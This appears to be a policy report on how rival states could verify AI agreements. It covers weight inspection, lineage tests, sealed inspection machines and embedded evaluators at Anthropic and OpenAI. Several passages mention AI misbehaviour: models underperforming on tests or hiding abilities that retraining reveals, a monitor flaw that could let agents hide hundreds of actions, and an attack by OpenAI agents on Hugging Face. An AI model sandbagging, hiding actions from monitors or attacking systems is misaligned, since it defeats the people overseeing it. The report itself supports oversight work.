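An inspector can read a model's size and most of its design from its weight files in seconds. It takes more work to find out whether the model was derived from another, and still more to learn what it can do after retraining. It is hardest to tell from a model's internal workings whether it has abilities it does not show.

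### Size and design

Many open-weight models come in a format that begins with a header, a few kilobytes long, which lists the name and dimensions of every table. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads these headers without downloading the rest of the file. An inspector could use Lantern 3's header to confirm the declared 200 billion parameters, count the layers, and work out most of the architecture, meaning how the model's parts fit together.

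A model's size is a poor guide to how much computing its training took. DeepMind's Chinchilla model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now use far more. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives figures for 257 base models. Among those that use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters and 210 for models between 10 and 100 billion.

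At Chinchilla's ratio, Lantern 3 would have taken 4.8×10^24 FLOP to train. At 210 tokens per parameter, it would have taken 5×10^25, about ten times as much. The EU threshold lies between the two. The developer declared 5 trillion tokens, or 25 per parameter. That is low by recent standards, so an inspector might well ask about it, but could not tell from the size of the files whether it was true.

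### Whether one model descends from another

Training starts from random numbers, and the finished weights keep traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models share an origin. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. The test matches every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models started separately, the fifth unit in one is as likely to match any other unit in the second model as it is to match the fifth. The units tend to match in order if one model descends from the other, so the test calculates how likely that order is to arise by chance.

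The team tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test worked even on a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that first matches the units of the two models by comparing their responses to the same inputs. It still found the connection after the team retrained whole layers from scratch. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a faster method that needs only the weights and also works after shuffling. In its experiments, every related pair scored higher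 than every unrelated one, but most of the models were tiny, and the language models in the main test had only about 30 million parameters.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. They tested it on 15 public models with eight possible parent models. It named the right parent for all 13 models that had one and didn't name a parent for the other two. Bin Adil and Aamir also designed the test, so an independent trial would be useful.

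The tool is set to avoid false accusations even if it misses some real cases, partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in their weights. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. Two governments would need to settle the method, the threshold and the referee before any dispute over an agreement.

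Lineage tests could support an agreement that lets companies keep their existing models but not train better ones, such as the one MIRI has drafted. If a model is unrelated to every declared model, someone must have trained it separately. A related model might be a permitted update, but the tests do not measure how much training the developer added. Thakur and Khoury's score also does not show which of two related models came first.

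None of these tests detects distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so it counts as unrelated to its teacher even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. An inspector would still need the training data to find evidence of distillation.

### Judging ability from the numbers alone

Running a model on a long set of tests is slow, and it gives the model a chance to underperform. It would help inspectors if they could judge its ability from the weights alone. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, propose a score based on a model's final layer. The layer amplifies some patterns in its input more than others, and a standard calculation gives a number for the strength of each. In its simplest form, the score is:

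score = ½ ln(A/G) + constant

A is the arithmetic mean of these strengths and G is their geometric mean. If all the strengths are equal, A/G is 1 and the score is at its minimum. For strengths of 1 and 4, A is 2.5, G is 2 and A/G is 1.25. Better models are expected to have lower scores.

The correlation between this score and test accuracy was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a random ordering would produce a correlation as strong as −0.77 about one time in twenty. An inspector might do as well by ranking the models by size, since larger models in a family usually perform better.

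The score is even less suited to comparing rival models. Wilson and colleagues derived it for models trained on the same data, and they warn that it cannot directly compare models whose final layers differ in width. It worked much better for tracking one model during training. For two of the Pythia models, the correlation between the score and the error on a language test was above 0.96. An auditor might therefore use it to check that a developer had put the saved copies of a model in the right order.

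Another approach is to have an AI system read the weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read a small transformer's weights and work out what the transformer would compute. It was right 99.0% of the time on transformers it had not seen, but these were far smaller than any model an agreement would cover. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read small networks from their raw weights, but its edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated testing.

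None of the methods described here reliably estimates a large model's capabilities from its weights alone. Inspectors still have to run the model, preferably after retraining it.

### The case for looking inside

Most outside testers get black-box access, which means they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't see inside it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. A model can receive more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input would trigger. A developer that knows the questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

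With white-box access, auditors can examine and change the model itself. They can calculate how small changes in an input would affect the output, and use this to search systematically for inputs that cause failures. They can also alter the model's intermediate calculations, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the code, the training data and the results of the developer's own tests, because these help auditors work out where to look for problems.

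Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that inspecting a model's internals can give better evidence that it lacks a fault than questioning it can. Suppose auditors want to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. By asking questions, they can only collect examples in which it does not. If they find no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal calculations, they have better grounds for thinking it never will. A similar finding about a dangerous skill could help set an upper limit on the model's ability, which tests cannot do. But Casper and colleagues say the methods are imperfect and nobody has yet managed to analyse a large model thoroughly.

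*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should start by querying the system. This tests the actual system, works on any kind of model, and exposes the developer to less risk than deeper access would. The paper calls this black-box access the necessary minimum and leaves open when auditors need more. It disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest, but the lower risk of theft matters a great deal between rival states.

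Later work supports the case for white-box access unevenly, with stronger evidence so far that auditors need to retrain models than that they can interpret them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree that inspecting a model's internals could reveal harmful abilities that it shows only in certain settings. But in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the auditors got little help from the models' internal calculations and much more from retraining.

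Inspectors may have more success if they can compare two versions of a model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a method that looks for hidden abilities by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning, without needing the training data. An inspecting state could ask for both versions, but it would have to be sure that the earlier one was genuine. That would be easier if the developer had declared its hash at the time.

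### What inspectors could take home

Giving inspectors fuller access lets a rival steal more. An inspector who copied the weights would have the whole result of the training run, and the inspecting state could then retrain the model for its own purposes. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft as one of the main risks of remote evaluation and expect governments to be among the most capable thieves.

As with training records, inspectors could also remember an idea without copying anything. For example, anyone who understood the header of a weight file could have noticed the move from LSTMs to transformers. Inspectors looking for a secret improvement of this kind would learn how it worked as soon as they found it. Better data or a better training schedule would be harder to notice, because it changes the numbers in the tables but not the names and dimensions in the header.

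Partial access can also reveal more about a model than it seems to. Casper and colleagues think a small sample of the weights would be fairly safe to share, but some intermediate results would not. If an inspector knows that a number entering a layer was 2 and sees that multiplying it by a single weight gave 6, the inspector can work out that the weight is 3. With enough such results, the inspector could reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues recommend a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have somebody rule on them.

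### Three ways to limit access

The most open arrangement is an inspection on the developer's premises, where visitors work freely on the developer's machines and take no copies away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 300 or more inspectors from about 80 countries. They also suggest confidentiality agreements like those that bind a company's staff. These would do little to restrain a rival country's intelligence officer, whose government would reward the theft. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but consider it unfeasible at present.

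A second option is a sealed machine that runs the inspectors' programs and returns only agreed answers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the programs can do anything to the model except copy it out of the machine. The inspectors can practise on a mock model first, and either encryption or guards from both states could protect the machine. According to Baker and colleagues, small clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built.

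A strict limit on the length of the answers would make it impossible to steal the model's weights through them. A hundred numbers of four bytes each come to 400 bytes, less than a billionth of a one-terabyte model. The limit might not protect the architecture, since a few hundred bytes are enough to describe a clever idea, so the developer would need to check the meaning of each question as well as the length of the answer.

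Comparing hashes is the most restrictive option. It shows whether the weights have changed without revealing anything about the model's design. Any update changes the hash, so inspectors would also need a lineage test, run inside a sealed machine, to tell whether a new version descends from the old one.

| Arrangement | What inspectors can find out | What the owner risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
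| Free access on the owner's premises | Almost anything that current methods can reveal | Copied weights, and ideas that inspectors remember | Rivals are unlikely to agree to it |
| Sealed machine with agreed answers | Size, lineage, scores before and after retraining | Ideas that leak through badly chosen questions | Inspectors cannot easily follow up a surprise |
| Comparison of hashes | Whether the file has changed | Almost nothing | Shows nothing about ability |

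### Why nobody can prove a deletion

If inspectors found a forbidden model, the obvious remedy would be to have the developer delete it. The inspectors could watch the developer wipe a drive and use a hash to prove that the drive had held the right model, but this would not show that the developer had no other copies.

Ordinary training produces many copies of a model's weights because, as Barnett explains, developers run many instances on different chips at once and save versions along the way. Training Lantern 3 needs the memory of at least 40 H100s, so its 2,000 chips might have held up to 50 complete sets of weights at any moment. A log could record every copy the developer made through the normal software. But researchers have shown that weights may be recoverable from a chip's physical emissions or power use, and a developer could do this to its own hardware much more easily than an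 outside thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

He concludes that once a dangerous model exists, other states would have to monitor its developer's chips to make sure nobody runs it, and watch for attempts to move the weights elsewhere. Even that might fail, because somebody could have copied the weights before the monitoring began. It would be much easier to prevent the model from being trained.

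If inspectors stole a model, the owner likewise could not confirm that the inspecting state had kept a later promise to destroy it. If the model reappeared under another name, as Miqu-70B did, a lineage test might identify it, but only if the owner could obtain the renamed model's weights.

A copy made inside a sealed machine comes closest to being an exception. If the machine has had no outside connection and both sides have guarded it throughout, they can destroy its drives and memory together and be fairly confident that this copy is gone.

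### A visit to Lantern 3

Suppose two rival states have agreed to ban models that solve more than 50% of the Cybench hacking exercises after retraining. The inspecting state wants to check Lantern 3, whose developer declared a score of 40%. Four inspectors travel to the company's building in Shanghai, where both sides have installed a sealed machine with 40 H100s.

The inspectors have already written their programs and tested them on a mock model. The developer gave the mock model a common, older architecture to avoid revealing Lantern 3's. The developer therefore had to write the code that connects the inspectors' programs to the real model, and the inspectors cannot read that code. AVERI accepted the same limitation in the Gemini pilot, but these two states have agreed that a software checker will confirm that the hidden code performs only a short list of operations.

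On the first day, both teams examine the machine and cut its outside connections. The developer loads the weights, and the machine confirms that their hash matches the one in the declaration and that the model has 200 billion parameters.

On the second day, the inspecting state checks Lantern 3's lineage, because it suspects that the model is based on one stolen from one of its own companies. It can bring a compressed fingerprint of the stolen model to Shanghai instead of the model itself. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produces such fingerprints, which take up only about 1.5 megabytes. The machine compares the fingerprint with Lantern 3 without revealing it to the developer, and finds no relation. It then compares Lantern 3 with the developer's previous model, Lantern 2, and finds that they are related, which the register entry did not mention. The declared 6×10^24 FLOP must have left out the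 computing that went into their common ancestor, which could explain why Lantern 3 performs better than its declared training would suggest.

On the third day, the machine runs Cybench. Lantern 3 solves 40% of the exercises, as declared. The inspectors' program then retrains it on sixteen worked solutions to other hacking problems, and the score rises to 58%. The developer reads the one-page report to check that it contains only the agreed answers, and both teams watch a shredder destroy the machine's drives.

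| Stage | What the inspecting state learns | What the inspected state learns |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The general format in which the model runs | Which kinds of test its rival will use |
| Hash and size | The declared file is the one under test, and its size is correct | Nothing new |
| Lineage | No sign of the suspected theft, and an undeclared link to Lantern 2 | Its rival suspected a theft |
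| Cybench and retraining | Scores of 40% and 58% | The same scores, and how easily the hidden ability returns |

The inspecting state now knows that Lantern 3 is over the limit, but not whether the company deliberately hid the ability. It has not seen the architecture, so it cannot tell whether the company has found a more efficient method, and it has learned nothing about any model the company did not load. It can demand that the company delete Lantern 3, but it could only watch the destruction of copies the company chose to produce.

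## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Inspectors who visit for three days, as in the Lantern 3 example, learn only about the model that the developer loads. People who worked inside the company for months could also see its experiments and unreleased models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators something closer to this longer, broader access. The companies chose the evaluators, none of whom works for a rival government. Whatever the companies still withheld from them is probably what they would guard most closely from a foreign inspector.

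### The September promises

The idea of putting outside evaluators inside AI companies came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who included it among his proposals in an essay on 12 September. The essay called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would give evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise followed alarm over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face in July.

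Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI now cites the accord as a reason for its programme and doesn't mention Altman's promise. thezvi suspects the company is retreating to the accord because it is the weaker commitment.

Evaluators had worked under tighter rules until then. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June through a programming interface, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents. They could read internal code, but they were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according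 to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public version was a broad summary that could not reveal what OpenAI had removed.

### What Anthropic opened

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

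METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
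2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
3. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are restricted, but news reports disagree about how strictly the architecture is withheld. CNA's account says it is "off limits" to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions only "certain model architecture details", which it says Anthropic may redact from publications. UA.News also describes architecture as something that may be redacted. METR's staff may be unable to see how the models are built, or they may see some of it but be unable to disclose it. In either case, a foreign government reading METR's reports would learn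 little about the architecture.

### What OpenAI opened

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff the team can speak to |
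| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only this run, and a second study still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

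OpenAI says it will give the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. The list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes saved copies of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff.

Apollo has a team of six and will publish two reports. The first will cover whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers. The second will cover tests, use inside the company and the chance of detecting such behaviour. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses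 to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

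Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The team will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

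Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. thezvi thinks a bigger gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

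### Whether the evaluators are independent

Publication rights were the hardest part of the negotiations. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more flexible late in the talks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix any problems before an assessor publishes them.

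Money is less of a problem than it could be. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. But both depend on the companies for access, which they could lose by publishing something the companies dislike.

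Goodfire is in the most awkward position. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though useful.

The programme's critics included three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access during the week Balesni left. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and none had a good answer. thezvi does not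 judge whether the dismissals were justified but warns that they could make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators.

Even well-treated evaluators may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's six-person team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

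METR's experience at OpenAI supports his view. After the Hugging Face attack, two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Six people might still be enough for a narrower question, such as whether a company's models are improving faster than its computing power can explain.

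### What METR found out about efficiency

METR answered that question for Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, says it began before the embedded-evaluator scheme and is separate from it. METR saw internal figures on computing and staffing, saw test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

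Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI in their work.

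A state that counted Anthropic's chips would have missed this, and one that tested only public models might have missed it too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

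Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how such a change could affect a compute threshold. On their scale, the best models have gained about 0.55 points a year, with about 0.30 coming from better methods and data and most of the rest from growth in computing. If the yearly gain doubled to 1.10 points while computing still contributed 0.25, better methods and data would have to contribute 0.85. The computing needed for a given capability would then fall about 150-fold in a year instead of sixfold, so a project that needed 3,200 chips would need about 20 a year later.

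The calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the yearly fall is about 16-fold, and if it is 3 times as fast, the fall is about 4,000-fold. The 4,000-fold figure is hard to believe. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's index behaves like Ho and colleagues' scale.

METR's estimate has weaknesses. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because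 speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but others cannot easily check its work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts this, but says that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster.

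METR appears free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

An evaluator who cannot see a model's architecture can still estimate how much more efficient a developer has become, because that requires only test results and the total computing power used. It is harder to find out why efficiency improved. The evaluator might notice a better balance between model size and data in the training records, but could not see a change of architecture such as the move from LSTMs to transformers. Hiding the architecture from evaluators would therefore matter less for an agreement that limits what models can do than for one that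 bans research into new methods.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

In another dangerous industry, nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at every operating plant, usually at least two per site. Its regulations require operators to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is on the way.

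METR's office and access at Anthropic sound similar to those of a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, but METR's position is much weaker. Resident inspectors are federal employees, so the operator cannot choose them or send them away, and the commission can fine the operator or order it to shut down a reactor. The commission also moves inspectors to another site after several years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and its only real power is to publish.

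A nuclear inspector's task is also easier to define than an AI evaluator's. A reactor has a licensed design that changes slowly, so an inspector can compare the plant with its documents and call in specialists when something looks wrong. An AI company can change its training methods from week to week, and there is no approved design to compare them with. Reactor operators also risk less by letting an inspector see how the plant works, because knowing a reactor's design doesn't let anyone build one cheaply.

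### If the evaluator worked for a rival government

Anthropic's redaction rules would not work between rival states. They control what METR publishes, and they depend on METR keeping the redacted material confidential. An evaluator from a rival government would report to that government first, so anything confidential would leak as soon as the evaluator saw it. The developer would therefore have to withhold from the evaluator every category of information that Anthropic can now redact, including much of the evidence about why its research has sped up.

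States would not grant employee-level access either. A foreign official who talked with researchers every day could pick up a valuable idea or recruit an informant. States would be more likely to copy OpenAI's escorts, approved lists of staff and devices that stay on site. The inspecting state would object to the devices, because a computer supplied by the developer could record everything the evaluator looked at.

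Some of OpenAI's other terms would defeat the purpose of an inspection. A state could use the time allowed for fixing a problem before publication, which makes sense for a security flaw, to remove evidence of a forbidden training run. If evaluators could examine only one training run agreed in advance, the state could do its forbidden work in another. Transluce also cannot report publicly on internal models, which are mainly what an inspecting state would want to report on.

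Apollo's rule about employee statements might work better between states than the rest. If the inspected state refused to confirm an employee's statement, the refusal would go on record, and if it confirmed a false one, it would be committed to a claim later evidence could contradict, as with a false register entry. Transluce's record of refused requests would also be useful because it would show the inspecting state where its access ended.

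The best argument for using the pilot as a model is that states might not need to send their own inspectors. Each could place independent evaluators in its own companies and exchange the evaluators' conclusions on a few agreed questions, such as whether any internal model exceeds a capability limit. METR's November report comes close to this. Any foreign government could learn from it that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that more computing power was not the reason, while most of the details that could help a competitor stayed secret. The conclusion is more believable because it was uncomfortable for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

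But a rival government would still have to trust evaluators it had not chosen, without seeing their evidence. American officials would probably doubt a favourable report on DeepSeek from a Chinese organisation, because they could not tell whether it had been free to publish an unfavourable one. Evaluators also give foreign intelligence services another target. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluators, like registers, would also miss any project that a government moved to a military laboratory.

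## Whether rival states would accept inspection

A government that admits a rival's inspectors must expect them to report everything they see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection must reveal enough to show that the inspected state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state could use the information to attack or overtake it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

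### How much an inspection can safely reveal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly develop a weapon. The other offers it concessions for holding back and withdraws them if it detects cheating. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the first state will keep to the deal if:

[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that secret work succeeds within a given period, and t is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other state could offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than with no deal, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

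Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1, in arbitrary units. The table shows how good detection must be to deter cheating.

| Chance that secret work succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 79% |

More efficient AI training would probably raise p, because a secret project would need fewer chips and could finish sooner. Inspectors would then have to see more to deter the same violation.

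The inspected state's security limits how much inspectors can see. Suppose the state could safely open itself only far enough to give inspectors a 30% chance of detecting secret work. If that work had a 10% chance of success, any chance of detection between 17% and 30% would suit both states, but if it had a 20% chance of success, no arrangement would. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit the two states could always find a workable deal without perfect detection, however tempting it was to cheat.

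The model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would make little difference, but that more of them would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. This matters for AI because tests for hidden progress may produce many false alarms.

It also assumes that the inspecting state responds when it detects cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If a cheat expected a response only half the time, the detection rate needed in the first row of the table would double to 33%. In the last row, even perfect detection would not be enough.

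Coe and Vaynman test their theory on arms negotiations of the past century. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. The powers failed to limit air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain refused to admit them. The British navy feared that visitors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

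Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office concealed weapons work, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. If China or the United States refused to open an AI laboratory, its rival could also wrongly take the refusal as a sign that it was hiding something.

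### When the evidence is the secret

Chip counting resembles the naval treaties because the largest data centres are visible to satellites and only a few companies make the chips. As training becomes more efficient, the problem looks more like limiting aircraft. An ordinary commercial data centre can train a dangerous model, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is doing so. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, for much the same reason.

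Inspectors could tell the difference, but they would also see other things. How much the inspected state would lose from this depends on which rule the inspectors were checking.

| Rule | Evidence of compliance | What a rival could gain from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training computing | Records of chip use and electricity | The size and weak points of data centres |
| Limit on capability | Test scores, preferably after retraining | Knowledge of how strong the model is |
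| Ban on new training methods | Code and records of experiments | The methods themselves |

In most of Coe and Vaynman's cases, the secrets that were dangerous to reveal happened to be in the same place as the evidence. Iraq, for example, could in principle have moved Saddam's bodyguards to another building. But a developer cannot separate its training methods from the evidence about them, so the ban on research is the hardest of the three rules for rivals to inspect.

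A capability limit is easier to accept, because inspectors can see a model's score without learning how the developer achieved it. But the score could still embarrass a state that was further behind than it claimed, much as inspections would have embarrassed Britain. Records of chip use carry a different risk. If governments were prepared to sabotage each other's AI projects, as the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes, a plan of a data centre's power and cooling systems would help them choose targets.

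Coe and Vaynman describe two ways to reduce the trade-off. One is to limit what inspections cover. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 succeeded with narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether each missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others. A secure enclave that reports only whether a model's score is above a limit would work similarly.

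Another option is to use a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. Both sides must then trust the third party to report violations and to keep spies out. The inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. If a secure enclave on the chip does the checking instead, both sides must trust the company that made the chip.

### Measuring each other's bombs

Most arms control counts objects, but a capability evaluation measures performance. The closest precedent may be from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured the strength of each other's bombs in a pair of nuclear explosions.

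The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Originally, each side had to check the other's compliance from a distance with its own instruments. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, and each accused the other of cheating. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), American participants recall about 160 such claims on file in Geneva.

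At first the two governments could not agree on how to measure yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, which estimate yield from ground shaking, often recorded thousands of kilometres away. By one estimate of the time, these could be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 once scientists had calibrated them for the Soviet test site. At that accuracy, a reading of 150 kilotons could have come from a legal test of 115 kilotons or an illegal one of 195.

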